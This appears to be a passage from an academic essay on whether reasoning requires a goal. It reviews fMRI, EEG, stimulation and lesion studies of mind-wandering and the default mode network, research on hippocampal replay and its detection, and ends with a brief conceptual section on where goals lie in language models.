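*Wandering minds* (2007) linked mind-wandering to activity in the default mode network (DMN) and found more activity there in people who said their minds tended to wander. But Christoff, Gordon and colleagues (2009) explain in *Experience sampling during fMRI reveals default network and executive system contributions* that imaging studies up to then had measured mind-wandering only indirectly. Researchers compared easy or well-practised tasks with demanding ones and collected reports of wandering in a separate session outside the scanner. Critics argued that an easy task may leave people free to watch their surroundings, and that activity in the medial prefrontal cortex might reflect this watchfulness rather than mind-wandering.

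Christoff and colleagues therefore asked people about mind-wandering during the scan. Fifteen students saw a digit every two seconds and pressed a button unless it was a 3, which appeared 5 percent of the time. About once a minute, they were interrupted and asked to rate how far their attention had been on the task, from "completely on task" to "completely off task", and whether they had been aware of where it was. Each student was asked 96 times, and reported being off task 43 percent of the time and on task 54 percent. The rest of the answers were in the middle of the scale. The students also pressed the button by mistake for more 3s shortly before they reported being off task, which is some evidence that their reports were accurate.

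The researchers compared the ten seconds before off-task reports with the ten seconds before on-task reports. Several DMN regions were more active before off-task reports, as they expected. The two main executive regions, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, were also more active then. This counts against the claim that the two networks can't be active together, although ten seconds is long enough for them to have been active at different moments. The sample was small, and so were some of the active areas. The one in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex covered only six points of the image.

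Both networks were most active when the students hadn't noticed that their minds were wandering. Christoff and colleagues used this to choose between three explanations of the executive activity. The students might have been juggling the task and their own thoughts, or trying to bring their attention back to the digits. In either case they would presumably have known that their minds had wandered, so the activity should have been stronger when they were aware of it. The third explanation is that the wandering thoughts themselves involved conflict, such as a gap between what a student wanted and their actual situation. The researchers thought this was the most likely, since people's minds often wander to unresolved matters.

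If that is right, the students may have been doing something close to reasoning while their minds wandered. But some of their off-task thoughts may have been goal-directed, like doing calculus homework during a lecture. The executive activity might have come from those thoughts rather than from drifting thought.

*Neural Correlates of Ongoing Conscious Experience* (Stawarczyk, Majerus and colleagues, 2011) classified thoughts more finely, by whether they were related to the task and whether they depended on something the person was perceiving. The four resulting categories were concentrating on the task, being distracted by a noise or an itch, thinking about how the task is going, and mind-wandering. DMN activity was higher when thoughts were unrelated to the task, and also when they were independent of perception. So someone wondering how much longer the experiment will last may have a more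 active DMN than someone watching the screen, even though she is still thinking about the task. These categories don't separate directed from undirected thought either.

DMN activity also depends on how well a person does the task while her mind wanders. Kucyi (2016) reports that the DMN signal was highest when intense mind-wandering coincided with steady performance, and that neither alone explained the signal as well. An example would be someone who knits without dropping a stitch while thinking about her holiday. DMN activity therefore isn't a simple measure of how far the mind has wandered.

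### Constraints on thought

Christoff, Irving and colleagues later proposed a theory that is closer to the question about goals, because it classifies thoughts by how they change over time and not by their relation to a task. In *Mind-wandering as spontaneous thought* (2016), they call thought spontaneous when nothing strongly constrains either the content of each mental state or the transition from one to the next. These constraints can be deliberate or automatic. People impose deliberate constraints through cognitive control, as when someone keeps bringing her attention back to a dull lecture. Automatic constraints hold attention without such control, as when a buzzing fly or an emotional worry distracts a reader against her will.

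Deliberate constraints are weakest in dreaming, somewhat stronger in mind-wandering, stronger still in creative thinking and strongest in goal-directed thought. Automatic constraints are low to moderate in dreaming, mind-wandering and creative thinking. When they become very strong, thought turns into rumination or obsession and is no longer spontaneous. Thought can therefore be directed without having a goal, as in Irving's own account.

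Christoff and colleagues suggest that the executive network, which was active in both of Spreng and colleagues' planning tasks, imposes deliberate constraints, and that the salience network and a related attention network could impose automatic ones. They divide the DMN into three parts: a core, a part centred on the medial temporal lobe that is important for memory and imagination, and a third whose role is less clear.

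Research on dreaming gives this scheme some support. An earlier meta-analysis compared REM sleep, the stage in which people dream most, with resting while awake. In REM sleep the medial temporal part of the DMN was more active and parts of the executive network were less active, while the core was about equally active in both. This is roughly what we would expect if the executive network holds thoughts in place and the medial temporal part supplies new ones. But REM sleep differs from waking rest in many ways besides how freely thoughts move.

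Most of the scheme is still hypothetical. In a conference abstract on a later scanning study, Wood-Anderson, Zamani and colleagues, including Christoff, write that very little imaging work has examined how natural changes in the movement of thought correspond to changes in the brain.

It is also unclear where inference fits in the theory. When Martin puts Clare's two remarks together and concludes that she lied, his memory of them seems to constrain his next thought quite tightly, because the remarks support that conclusion and not just any other. The constraint isn't deliberate, since he isn't using cognitive control. It also isn't much like the constraint from the buzzing fly, which keeps attention where it is, whereas the remarks lead him to something new. Christoff and colleagues could call it a weak automatic constraint, or say that his thought briefly stopped being spontaneous. Either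 way, he could have drawn the conclusion without a goal, because only their deliberate constraints require one.

### Telling drifting thought from off-task thought

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. It locates activity less precisely than fMRI but follows changes within milliseconds. In 2021 Julia Kam, Irving and colleagues used EEG to look for differences between thoughts that are merely off task and thoughts that move freely. According to Neuroscience News' *Where Do Our Minds Wander?*, they first taught 39 adults to distinguish four features of thought: whether it was related to the task, whether it was moving freely, whether the person was deliberately constraining it, and whether something was constraining it automatically. The participants then did the arrow-key task and occasionally rated their latest thoughts on all four features.

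Different signals accompanied different features of thought. The P3 is a brief response to a stimulus such as an arrow. It was larger over the parietal cortex when people were thinking about the task, and larger over the frontal cortex when they were deliberately constraining their thoughts. Alpha waves, a slow rhythm of about 9 to 14 cycles a second, were stronger over the frontal cortex when thoughts moved freely from topic to topic. Neuroscience News mentions "more than two dozen" participants for the alpha result, fewer than the 39 who were trained.

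This is good evidence that drifting and being off task differ in the brain as well as in people's reports. But the strength of the alpha waves varied more during off-task, freely moving and unconstrained thought, so this measure didn't distinguish between them. In *Distinct timescales dissociate spontaneous thought dimensions*, Hua, Ge and colleagues (2025) found another difference in two EEG datasets. Whether thoughts were about the task changed over shorter periods than whether they were directed inwards or outwards.

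Kam, Rahnuma and colleagues (2025), in *Electrophysiological signatures of ongoing thoughts during naturalistic behavior*, studied thought during more ordinary activities and, unusually, asked about goals. Seven students each attended seven sessions and spent about 80 minutes of each doing whatever they liked on a computer, such as writing, watching videos or playing sudoku. About every two minutes, a box appeared with questions about their thoughts, including how freely moving they were, how hard it was to disengage from them, and how far they were "goal directed on a topic". Freely moving thought had much the same electrical pattern as in earlier laboratory studies. Goal-directed thought had its own pattern, which nobody had reported before.

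The researchers also trained a computer model to predict people's reports from their EEG. They scored it with a correlation on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across the seven features of thought, the scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.43 when the model was trained on data from the same person, and from 0.14 to 0.31 when it was tested on new people. If both answers to a question were equally common and the model made both kinds of mistake equally often, a score of 0.43 would mean it was correct about 72 percent of the time, and 0.14 about 57 percent. So the signals carry information about how people are thinking, but judging a single thought from them would often give the wrong answer.

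### Creativity and the two networks

Much of the evidence that the DMN and the executive network cooperate comes from research on creativity, which *The role of the default mode network in creativity* (2025) reviews. Early studies were correlational, and researchers are now trying to find out whether the DMN causes creative ideas, whether it connects remote ideas, and whether it helps people judge them. In a brain stimulation study, Ben Shofty and colleagues summarise a common account in which the DMN retrieves memories and generates ideas, the salience network picks out promising ones, and the executive network directs the process towards a goal.

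One experiment suggests that the balance between the DMN and the executive network shifts as the work goes on. Artists drew in a scanner and then evaluated their drawings. According to Christoff and colleagues' 2016 review, the medial temporal part of the DMN was more active while the artists were generating ideas, and the core of the DMN and regions of the executive network were more active during evaluation. Activity therefore shifted within the DMN as well as between the two networks.

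Bartoli, Devara and colleagues (2024), in *Default mode network electrophysiological dynamics and causal role in creative thinking*, recorded the networks directly in 13 patients with epilepsy, whose doctors had placed electrodes inside their brains to find the source of their seizures. In one task the patients looked at a coloured shape for 20 seconds and let their minds wander, then said what they had been thinking. In another they looked at an object such as a chair for 20 seconds while thinking of unusual uses for it, then listed the uses. The researchers concentrated on two rhythms, gamma and theta. Gamma activity, between 30 and 70 cycles a second, generally rises when nearby neurons become more active. The slower theta rhythm tended to fall as gamma rose.

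While the patients were thinking of uses, the two networks behaved alike in both rhythms. This fits the idea that people need both networks to come up with ideas and keep the suitable ones. When the patients started listing the uses, gamma activity rose further in the DMN but not in the executive network.

More surprisingly, gamma activity in the DMN was lowest while the patients let their minds wander, the only one of the four periods in which they had no problem to solve and nothing to report. It was about 20 percent above its starting level then, compared with about 25 percent while they were thinking of uses, about 31 percent while they were listing them, and about 35 percent while they were reporting their thoughts. Bartoli and colleagues think the network may respond mainly to retrieving memories, which people have to do when they report a train of thought. They also suggest that the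 coloured shape may have made it harder for the patients' minds to wander.

The creativity experiments can't show what happens in the brain when somebody thinks of something without looking for it, because their participants have an explicit goal, such as thinking of uses for a chair or making a drawing in a scanner. Individual ideas may come to them unbidden, but they are still looking for ideas. The experiments can show that the DMN contributes to directed thinking.

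### Stimulating the network directly

Imaging can show that a region is active during a kind of thinking, but not that the thinking depends on it. To find that out, researchers have to interfere with the region. Shofty, Gonen and colleagues (2022), in *The default network is causally linked to creative thinking*, did this with patients having brain tumours removed. Surgeons often keep such patients awake and stimulate the exposed surface of the brain to avoid removing tissue needed for speech. A small current temporarily disrupts an area only a few millimetres across.

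Of the 22 eligible patients, six had seizures and three had speech problems during the usual tests, which left 13. The researchers had located each patient's DMN with a scan before surgery. They stimulated a point in the network in nine patients and a point outside it in the other four. The patients had up to a minute per object to think of unusual uses, first for five objects without stimulation and then for five others with it.

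The patients listed fewer uses under stimulation, but the uses were no less original. The number fell about as much in patients whose planned site was outside the DMN as in those whose planned site was inside it. The researchers suspected that some of the actual sites differed from the planned ones, partly because the brain shifts during surgery. For the point recorded during each operation, they used the patient's earlier scan to see how closely the regions connected to that point resembled a standard map of the DMN. When they regrouped the patients by this resemblance, the number fell significantly only in the group with closer matches.

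The claim in the paper's title depends on this second analysis, which the researchers ran after the planned one found no difference between the sites. With 13 patients, reassigning a few can change the result. Everyone also did the unstimulated objects first, and all the patients had the same objects, so tiredness or harder objects could explain the overall fall. They wouldn't explain the difference between the regrouped patients. That difference is therefore the study's best evidence, but it needs to be replicated in a larger group.

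Bartoli and colleagues stimulated nine of their 13 patients with epilepsy during the second of three blocks of trials. They measured originality by how distant each answer was in meaning from the name of the object, on a scale from 0 to 2. The median score fell from 0.97 without stimulation to 0.94 with it, and it recovered in the third block, so tiredness is an unlikely explanation. Stimulation didn't affect how varied the answers were or how many categories they covered. But the researchers stimulated only sites in the DMN, so stimulating other regions might have had the same effect.

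The two studies don't agree about what the DMN contributes. Shofty and colleagues found fewer ideas but no loss of originality, while Bartoli and colleagues found a slight loss of originality but no change in variety, a measure that also depended on the number of ideas. Shofty and colleagues stimulated only the left side of the brain, and suggested that the right side might matter more for originality. Six of Bartoli and colleagues' nine sites were on the right, which partly fits this suggestion. The studies also scored originality differently. Shofty and colleagues based their scores on how rarely 92 healthy adults had given the same answer.

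Bartoli and colleagues found that stimulation had no effect on mind-wandering, but their measure could hardly have detected one. They scored the patients' reports by how distant in meaning they were from the coloured shape. Thoughts of dinner and of a sister's new flat are about equally far from a blue square, whether the patient drifted to them or was planning, so the score would have stayed the same if stimulation had made the patients' thoughts less free, more repetitive or more directed.

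Stimulating the DMN in people at rest has revealed little so far. Bartoli and colleagues mention a large study in which doctors stimulated the area around the posterior cingulate cortex in resting patients, with no notable effect. Shofty and colleagues suggest that researchers need a suitable task to detect an effect, and cite another study in which stimulating the posterior cingulate impaired memory. If stimulating the network does impair deliberate remembering and invention, the network is probably not specialized for undirected thought.

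### Damage to the network

Brain injuries also provide causal evidence. Kam, Mittner and Knight's *Mind-Wandering* reviews studies of patients with damage to two regions of the DMN. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower front of the brain, reported fewer task-unrelated thoughts than healthy people. They also reported fewer than patients with damage outside the DMN, so brain damage in general isn't the explanation. The difference appeared across three laboratory tasks of varying difficulty.

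Patients with damage to the hippocampus reported about as much mind-wandering as healthy people. But the researchers questioned them in quiet moments, with no particular task to do, and counted any thought that wasn't about their surroundings. Kam, Mittner and Knight point out that this differs from interrupting people during a task, so the hippocampus might still matter when a task competes for attention.

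The content of the patients' thoughts did change. They thought more about the present than healthy people did, and they tended to think in words about general facts, while healthy people more often pictured particular events. Patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage also thought more about the present. People seem to need these regions to imagine past and future scenes, which make up much of ordinary mind-wandering.

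If wandering thoughts can be verbal and factual after damage to the hippocampus, a patient might still draw idle inferences like Ruth's but find Martin's much harder. Ruth's conclusion in the shower depends on a general fact about shops in her town and a fact about today, and she doesn't have to picture anything to draw it. Martin has to remember two conversations. The prediction about patients is only a guess, because the reports that Kam, Mittner and Knight describe concern how often the mind wandered and what the thoughts were like, not whether the patients drew conclusions.

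The findings about ventromedial damage suggest that mind-wandering depends partly on the DMN. But the DMN could also support directed thinking, so it doesn't follow that thinking which depends on it is undirected.

The review also covers the executive network. When patients with damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex turned their attention inwards, their alpha waves didn't change the way healthy people's did. Kam, Mittner and Knight conclude that the region is critical for thought that doesn't depend on a stimulus. Their conclusion goes somewhat too far, since the finding is about an electrical signal, not whether the patients could have such thoughts.

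### Weak currents through the scalp

Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) is much easier to carry out, because it needs only a weak current between electrodes on the head. The current is supposed to make the cortex more excitable under the positive electrode and less excitable under the negative one, which would let researchers raise or lower activity in healthy volunteers. The results for mind-wandering have been inconsistent.

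One group placed the positive electrode over the right inferior parietal lobule, part of the DMN, and the negative electrode over the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. People's minds wandered less than when the electrodes were reversed, and two later studies found the same. Two others found no such reduction, though one of them put the negative electrode on the cheek. Even the studies that found a reduction changed two networks at once, so they can't show which one mattered. It is also odd that making part of the DMN more excitable would reduce wandering if the DMN produces it. The group proposes that the stimulation weakened connections within the network, and their scans gave this some support.

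In an early experiment and several later ones, stimulating the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, part of the executive network, seemed to make people's minds wander more. But Kam, Mittner and Knight's team found no effect when they repeated the first experiment in a larger, preregistered study with the same current and task. Their statistical analysis favoured the conclusion that there was no effect to find. The team then used smaller electrodes and a task that required more control, and people's minds wandered less.

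So stimulating the same region has increased wandering, decreased it or left it unchanged, depending on the study. Kam, Mittner and Knight suggest that the current gives people more mental resources, which go to the task if it is demanding and to wandering if it isn't. That is possible, but because it could explain either result, it needs to be tested separately. They also think the studies together point to a critical role for the region, which is hard to accept given that the preregistered replication failed.

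*Transcranial direct current stimulation of the medial prefrontal cortex dampens mind-wandering* reports that stimulating a region of the default mode network reduced mind-wandering in men. Some other tDCS results have failed to replicate, so it would be unwise to rely on this one until someone has repeated it.

### From brain activity back to thought

A reverse inference is a conclusion about what someone was thinking, or how, based on which part of her brain was active. Concluding that someone's thought was undirected because a scan showed activity in her DMN is one example. Christoff and colleagues admitted in 2009 that their explanation of the executive activity was another. They noted that such inferences are least reliable for regions that many different mental processes can activate, which is true of most of the DMN.

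Bayes' rule shows how much a reverse inference can establish. Let U mean that the thought was undirected, D that it was directed, and A that the DMN was active, in the sense of being above some chosen level. Then:

P(U given A) = P(A given U) × P(U) ÷ [P(A given U) × P(U) + P(A given D) × P(D)]

The rule requires three numbers. For P(U), the share of undirected thoughts before anyone looks at the scan, we can borrow the 43 percent of probes at which Christoff and colleagues' students were off task. This is probably too high, since some off-task thoughts have goals. For the other two, suppose that the DMN is active during 70 percent of undirected thoughts and 40 percent of directed ones. These figures are invented, but they make the DMN a fairly good sign of undirected thought. Out of 1,000 moments, we would then expect:

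| | DMN active | DMN not active | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undirected thought | 301 | 129 | 430 |
| Directed thought | 228 | 342 | 570 |
| Total | 529 | 471 | 1,000 |

The DMN is active at 529 moments, and the thought is undirected at 301 of them, or 57 percent. Seeing DMN activity on a scan therefore raises the probability that the thought is undirected from 43 to 57 percent. This is some evidence, but someone who concluded that the thought was undirected whenever the DMN was active would be wrong at 228 of those moments.

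The answer depends heavily on how often the DMN is active during directed thought. If the figure is 10 percent instead of 40, the probability that the thought was undirected rises to 84 percent. If it is 70 percent, the same as for undirected thought, the scan provides no evidence either way and the probability stays at 43 percent. For the probability to reach 95 percent, the DMN would have to be active about 25 times as often during undirected thought as during directed thought.

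Nothing suggests a difference that large. The DMN is active when people plan their own lives and when they apply familiar rules, and in Bartoli and colleagues' recordings it was more active when patients described their thoughts than when they were having them. For *Perceptual coupling and decoupling of the default mode network during mind-wandering*, Zhang, Bernhardt and colleagues (2022) scanned 29 people who either read factual sentences one word at a time or recalled a personal event in response to a cue such as the word "party". Some parts of the DMN were more active during reading, and others during remembering.

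Both activities were directed, because the volunteers were following instructions. Zhang and colleagues meant the remembering to imitate mind-wandering, because they think deliberate and spontaneous recall use the same mental processes. If they are right, both kinds of recall will activate much the same regions, and a scan that detects those processes can't show whether the person had a goal. The part of the DMN that is active may therefore better indicate what someone is thinking about than whether she is directing her thoughts.

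The right figures also depend on the situation. When people are looking at digits on a screen, directed thought mostly means attention to the screen, which quietens the DMN. An active DMN is therefore some evidence that the mind has wandered. When someone is lying awake at night, directed thought is more likely to mean planning the next day, so an active DMN would be much weaker evidence of wandering. The figures may also differ between people. *Individual variability in neural representations of mind-wandering* describes an attempt to study this by scanning three people in six sessions each.

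In principle, researchers could measure the probability that the reverse inference needs instead of calculating it. *Real-time fMRI-triggered experience sampling* describes a way to use the scan itself to time the questions, rather than asking at random moments and missing most of what people think. Researchers could interrupt people whenever the DMN became active and ask whether they had been pursuing a goal. The share who said no would be that probability, at least for those people in that situation.

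The executive activity that Christoff and colleagues found before off-task reports doesn't show that people reason while their minds wander, because many tasks that involve no inference also engage that network. Low activity in the network wouldn't have ruled out reasoning by the students either, since a quick and easy inference like Ruth's may use it very little.

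## Replay at rest as inference without a task

Brain scans like Christoff and colleagues' show that a region is active, but not what its activity represents. Researchers can sometimes tell from recordings of replay which places or pictures a resting brain is representing, and in what order. If the animal or person has never experienced them in that order, the brain has combined stored information into something new without being set a task, which looks somewhat like what Ruth does in the shower.

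### Routes that rats never took

The hippocampus contains neurons called place cells, each of which fires mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings. As a rat runs along a track, its place cells fire one after another. When the rat rests or sleeps, the same cells often fire again in the same order, or in reverse, but much faster, which is called replay. *Replay and representation dynamics in the hippocampus of freely flying bats* reports replay in six Egyptian fruit bats. Many neurons that had been active in flight fired again at rest, often in a similar order and much faster.

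Replay can differ from what the animal actually did. The review *The content of hippocampal “replay”* describes an experiment by Davidson and colleagues in which replayed journeys ran at a constant speed, roughly 15 to 20 times the rat's average, even when the rat had moved irregularly. In another experiment, by Gupta and colleagues, rats always ran from the central arm of a maze into either the left arm or the right. Their place cells sometimes fired in an order that matched a path from the left arm to the right, a shortcut the rats had never taken.

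*A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* offers a simpler explanation than that the rats had worked out the shortcut. In its computer simulation of a similar maze, replay selects stored experiences partly at random, and a run of selections sometimes crosses from one arm to the other, so a new sequence can arise by chance from old pieces. Better evidence of inference would be a sequence that follows from something the animal or person has learned and that old pieces wouldn't produce by themselves.

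### Pictures in an order nobody had seen

In *Human Replay Spontaneously Reorganizes Experience*, Liu, Dolan and colleagues (2019) looked for such a sequence in people. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head and tracks changes from one millisecond to the next.

The first study analysed data from 21 people. On the first day, participants saw eight pictures in a scrambled order and learned a rule for sorting them into two true sequences of four. For example, if a true sequence was W, X, Y, Z, they might see Y then Z, later X then Y, and after that W then X. On the second day, in the scanner, they saw eight new pictures scrambled in the same way. They answered 94 percent of questions about the true order correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Then they rested for five minutes with nothing to do.

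On the second day, before presenting the new pictures in scrambled order, the researchers had shown each person the same pictures in random order. They used the recordings from this stage to train a computer program to recognise the brain activity that each picture produced. They then applied the program to the resting recording and looked for patterns that followed one another in a consistent order and at a consistent interval. They found the true order, with about 40 milliseconds between pictures, but no sign of the scrambled order.

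Participants next learned that one of the two sequences ended in a reward, a picture of a pound coin that counted towards their pay. During a second five-minute rest, that sequence was replayed backwards, while the other still tended to run forwards. Reverse replay also becomes more common in rats after a reward, which is some reason to think the researchers had found the same phenomenon in people.

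However, participants in the first study had seen every neighbouring pair of pictures together. Their brains could have linked W to X and X to Y by association and then replayed the chain without using the rule. The second study, which analysed 22 other people, ruled this out by breaking up the pairs as well. A participant might see Z′, X, Y′ and Y, and then Z, W′, W and X′, where the marked letters belong to the other sequence. The true order still appeared at rest, again at about 40 milliseconds per step, so it must have come from the rule.

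In both studies, however, the researchers had quizzed participants on the true order before the rest, so participants had already inferred it deliberately and for a task. Some may also have gone over it during the rest, since the researchers didn't ask what they were thinking about. So the results show at most that a resting brain can repeat a conclusion the person has already reached.

In the second study, participants also rested for five minutes before they saw the new pictures, when they could not yet have drawn any conclusion about them. The researchers found signals for the positions in a sequence, regardless of which pictures filled them, and during this first rest the signals ran in reverse, from fourth to first. Liu and colleagues suggest that the brain may have been rehearsing the structure it had learned the day before, though they can't rule out that the pattern existed before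 that learning.

### Replay and the default mode network

Higgins, Liu and colleagues (2021) reanalyzed the same recordings in *Replay bursts in humans coincide with activation of the default mode* to find out what the rest of the brain was doing during replay. They divided the resting activity into 12 recurring patterns, each typically lasting less than a tenth of a second, and checked which patterns were more likely around the start of a replay.

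Two patterns stood out, one involving regions of the DMN and the other a rhythm over the parietal cortex that, according to earlier studies, appears when the dorsal attention network is less active. Both were more likely than usual for about half a second on either side of a replay. Replays also came in bursts separated by long quiet periods, and the bursts tended to coincide with clusters of these two patterns. When the researchers repeated the analysis on Liu and colleagues' second group, they again found an overall link between replay and both patterns. The intervals between replays were again shorter during the parietal pattern, but the difference was no longer statistically significant for the DMN pattern.

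Higgins and colleagues suggest that the DMN may coordinate replay so that it doesn't interfere with whatever else the brain is doing. This is plausible, but the data show only that replay and DMN activity occur together. Their co-occurrence also doesn't mean that replay is undirected, since the DMN is active in directed thinking too.

Two studies of schizophrenia used a similar picture-ordering task. *Impaired neural replay of inferred relationships in schizophrenia* reports that patients replayed the inferred order less at rest than healthy people did, and *Reduced coupling between offline neural replay events and default mode network activation* reports that patients' replay was less closely linked to DMN activation. If these differences are real, replay probably matters for how people organise what they have learned. But these two studies and those by Liu and colleagues and Higgins and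 colleagues all detect replay in much the same way, and that method has recently been questioned.

### Can researchers detect replay in resting people?

Temporally delayed linear modelling (TDLM) measures how consistently one decoded pattern follows another at a given delay. Liu, Dolan and colleagues (2021) set out the method in a paper on measuring replay in animals and humans. In *Challenges in replay detection by TDLM in post-encoding resting state*, Kern, Nagel and colleagues (2026) found no replay when they used it on 21 people who had learned how ten pictures were connected and then rested for eight minutes.

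To test whether the method could have detected replay, they inserted artificial replays into a recording of the same people resting before they had seen the pictures. They built these replays from each person's own brain responses to the pictures. The method detected them only when there were about 80 a minute, or 130 by a stricter test. Real replay is probably much rarer. In rodents it often accompanies ripples, brief high-frequency bursts in the hippocampus that occur about 20 to 25 times a minute when the animals rest after a task. Estimates for resting people are between 1.5 and 4 ripples a minute. Real replays may need to be even more frequent than 80 a minute to be detected, because the inserted patterns were probably clearer than real ones.

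Earlier tests of the method were too easy. Some inserted 2,000 or more replays a minute, and some used artificial background activity, which lacks the natural rhythms that can look like replay. Kern and colleagues found that scores fluctuated even in the recording made before participants had seen anything, possibly because of alpha waves.

A reviewer asked whether this implied "something more destructive" about every study that had found replay with the method. Kern and colleagues replied that the method might still work when replays are concentrated in a short period, and that reassessing earlier studies was beyond the scope of their paper. Bursts like those Higgins and colleagues described could help, although Kern and colleagues put the rate in one of Higgins's participants at only 9 to 40 a minute. They also acknowledge that their task may have produced less replay because it involved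 memorising connections instead of inferring an order. Raymond Dolan worked on both the original study and the critique, so the dispute is not between two separate groups of researchers.

A method can miss most replays without producing false detections. In Liu and colleagues' studies, each participant had a different assignment of pictures to positions. It is hard to see why a background rhythm would favour the rule's order over the order people had seen, and do so at the same speed in two groups. Still, positive results from an insensitive method deserve less confidence than they seem to at first, and both groups came from the same laboratory. A better check would use sequences whose order and timing researchers already know. *FASTIMAGES* provides recordings for this purpose from 70 people who watched rapid series of images, 30 of them with MEG.

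Direct recordings from neurons don't depend on the disputed method. *Human hippocampal and entorhinal neurons encode the temporal structure of experience* (Tacikowski, Kalender and colleagues, 2024) reports recordings from 17 patients with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The patients saw pictures of six people and had to judge, for example, whether each picture was a mirror image of one they had seen before. Unknown to them, the order followed a pattern in which only certain pictures could come next to each other. During breaks, neurons that responded to particular pictures fired within 30 milliseconds of one another in orders that matched the pattern, and did so more often as the experiment went on.

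This is good evidence that human brains replay sequences during breaks. But the patients had already seen these sequences, so the replay wasn't producing a new order, the way it seemed to in Liu and colleagues' study.

### Which experiences are worth replaying?

An animal has far more memories than it could replay. Mattar and Daw proposed in 2018 that the best memory to replay is the one that would most improve the animal's later choices. As *Exploring replay* explains, each replayed step in their model revises an estimate of how good an action is in a given place. The new estimate is the immediate reward plus the value of the place the action leads to, with that value reduced a little because it comes later.

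Suppose a rat knows that turning left at a junction leads to a chamber. It later enters the chamber from another side and finds food worth 10 units. If a reward one step away counts for nine-tenths of its value, replaying the left turn raises the rat's estimate of that turn's value from 0 to 0.9 × 10 = 9, without the rat having to turn left again.

The value of a replay is its gain multiplied by its need. Gain is how much more reward the rat will get on each visit to a place because the new estimate changes what it does there. Need is how often it can expect to be there, with earlier visits counting for more. Here is an invented example with three junctions:

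| Junction | Gain per visit | Need (expected visits) | Value of replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the nest, where another turn is slightly better | 0.5 | 12 | 6 |
| Far away, where another turn is much better | 20 | 0.1 | 2 |
| On a daily route, where the rat already takes the best turn | 0 | 15 | 0 |

The rat should first replay the junction near its nest, although the improvement there is only a fortieth of that at the distant junction. After that, it has nothing more to gain from replaying the near junction, so it should replay the distant one next. Replaying the daily route is useless, however often the rat takes it, because it wouldn't change what the rat does.

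The model also explains why replay runs in both directions. When a rat finds unexpected food, revising its estimate for the last step makes the step before that worth revising too, so replay runs backwards along the route. When the rat is about to set off, need is greatest for the places just ahead, which favours replaying forwards.

However, Mattar and Daw describe which replays would be most useful, not how a brain could select them. To calculate the gain, the brain would have to know what a replay would change before carrying it out. Zhou, Kahana and Schapiro (2026), in *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation*, consider this implausible. They add that experiments have contradicted the model's prediction that replay will always favour what matters for the present goal.

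In one model, the brain links each experience to its context, a fading blend of what came just before, and forms stronger links for experiences that are new or rewarding. At rest, one memory brings back its context, which brings back another memory that shares much of that context, and so on. The model reproduces many known patterns of replay, including the effects of reward, without calculating usefulness.

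Experiments on people suggest that replay may have more than one function. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* found a link between replay at rest and people's later ability to revise their plans. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that before a choice, people replayed possible paths more strongly when planning was more beneficial. After learning the outcome, they replayed paths they had visited less often recently, perhaps to keep the memories from fading.

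If Mattar and Daw are right, usefulness can organise a process in a creature that isn't trying to achieve anything. A sleeping rat isn't aiming to make better turns tomorrow. Its standing desire for food affects only how much each replay is worth. The rat doesn't replay a junction as a means of getting food, so the desire doesn't direct the replay in the way a defender of explicit ends could claim. The replay therefore has at most a functional aim. The same could be true if Zhou and colleagues are right, because replay might have the function of preserving memories even if nothing in the brain calculates which memories are useful.

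### Does a resting brain reason?

The rat at the junction is the best argument that replay is reasoning. The rat has stored the information that the left turn leads to the chamber and that the chamber contains food. Replay combines these into a new conclusion, that turning left is worthwhile. The result would have been different if the turn had led elsewhere or the chamber had been empty. If reasoning requires only a new conclusion based on stored information, the rat reasons in its sleep without an explicit end, and the explicit-end thesis is false. Levy's view that reasoning needn't be conscious or explicit also makes it easier to count the rat as a reasoner.

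Against this, McHugh and Way hold that inference is something a person does. Replay seems to be what philosophers call subpersonal, meaning that it goes on in some part of a person without being her own doing. When Tacikowski and colleagues asked their patients whether they had noticed any pattern in the pictures, none described the one their neurons were replaying. The patients had learned something, since they later responded more slowly to pictures that broke the pattern. But they couldn't have offered what they had learned as a reason for anything, whereas Ruth can tell us that the shop must be shut because it is a public holiday.

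This objection seems right about the human cases. Tacikowski's patients weren't aware of drawing any conclusion, and Liu and colleagues' participants drew theirs by deliberately applying a rule while awake. A revised estimate of how good a left turn is probably isn't a belief, either. It might be more like a slightly stronger habit. The line is harder to draw with rats, because nobody can ask them for their reasons. If a rat took the shortcut at its first opportunity after replaying it, the information would plainly be available to the whole animal, and calling the replay a mere mechanism would be less convincing. Even then, the rat might only be using a result that its hippocampus had computed.

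But the objection doesn't support the explicit-end thesis. It excludes replay because nobody draws the conclusion, and it would exclude replay even if replay had a goal. Someone who accepts the objection should therefore treat replay as irrelevant to whether reasoning needs an explicit end, and go back to cases like Ruth's and Martin's, in which a person does draw a conclusion.

Replay might still contribute to those cases, as one of the unconscious prompts to inference that McHugh and Way allow for. Perhaps Martin's brain replayed Clare's two remarks close together, and he then saw that they couldn't both be true. The inference would still be his, even though the replay that prompted it was subpersonal. Many of Kern and colleagues' participants said that parts of the sequence had flashed before their eyes while they rested. But the researchers detected no replay in the group, and they warn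 that the evidence connecting such experiences to replay is mixed. To test the idea, researchers would have to detect single replays reliably, interrupt people just after one, and ask what had come to mind.

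## Goals and idle processing in the design of artificial systems

A resting rat's hippocampus replays journeys without anyone arranging it, but a language model runs only when a person or another program gives it text and starts the calculation. The model consists of a huge set of numbers and a program that uses them to work out how the text is likely to continue. Once it has produced its answer, it computes nothing until the next call. A developer who wants it to have something like an idle thought therefore has to decide when to run it, what text to give it and what to do with the result.

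Artificial systems are helpful for finding out whether reasoning needs a goal, because a developer can read all the instructions she gave a model, whereas nobody can list everything Ruth wanted while she was in the shower. However, a model may also have goals that aren't in its instructions.

### Where a goal can lie

A goal in an artificial system can lie in the training objective, the score that developers try to improve by adjusting the model's numbers. In the first stage of training a language model, this score measures how well the model predicts the next word of human writing. A goal can also lie in an instruction, such as a request to summarise a report. It may lie in the system's own internal activity, if something there represents an outcome and steers what the system does.

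Training gives a system a functional aim, whether or not the system represents it. An instruction expresses an explicit end, but that end belongs to whoever wrote it. To have an explicit end of its own, a system would have to represent a goal.

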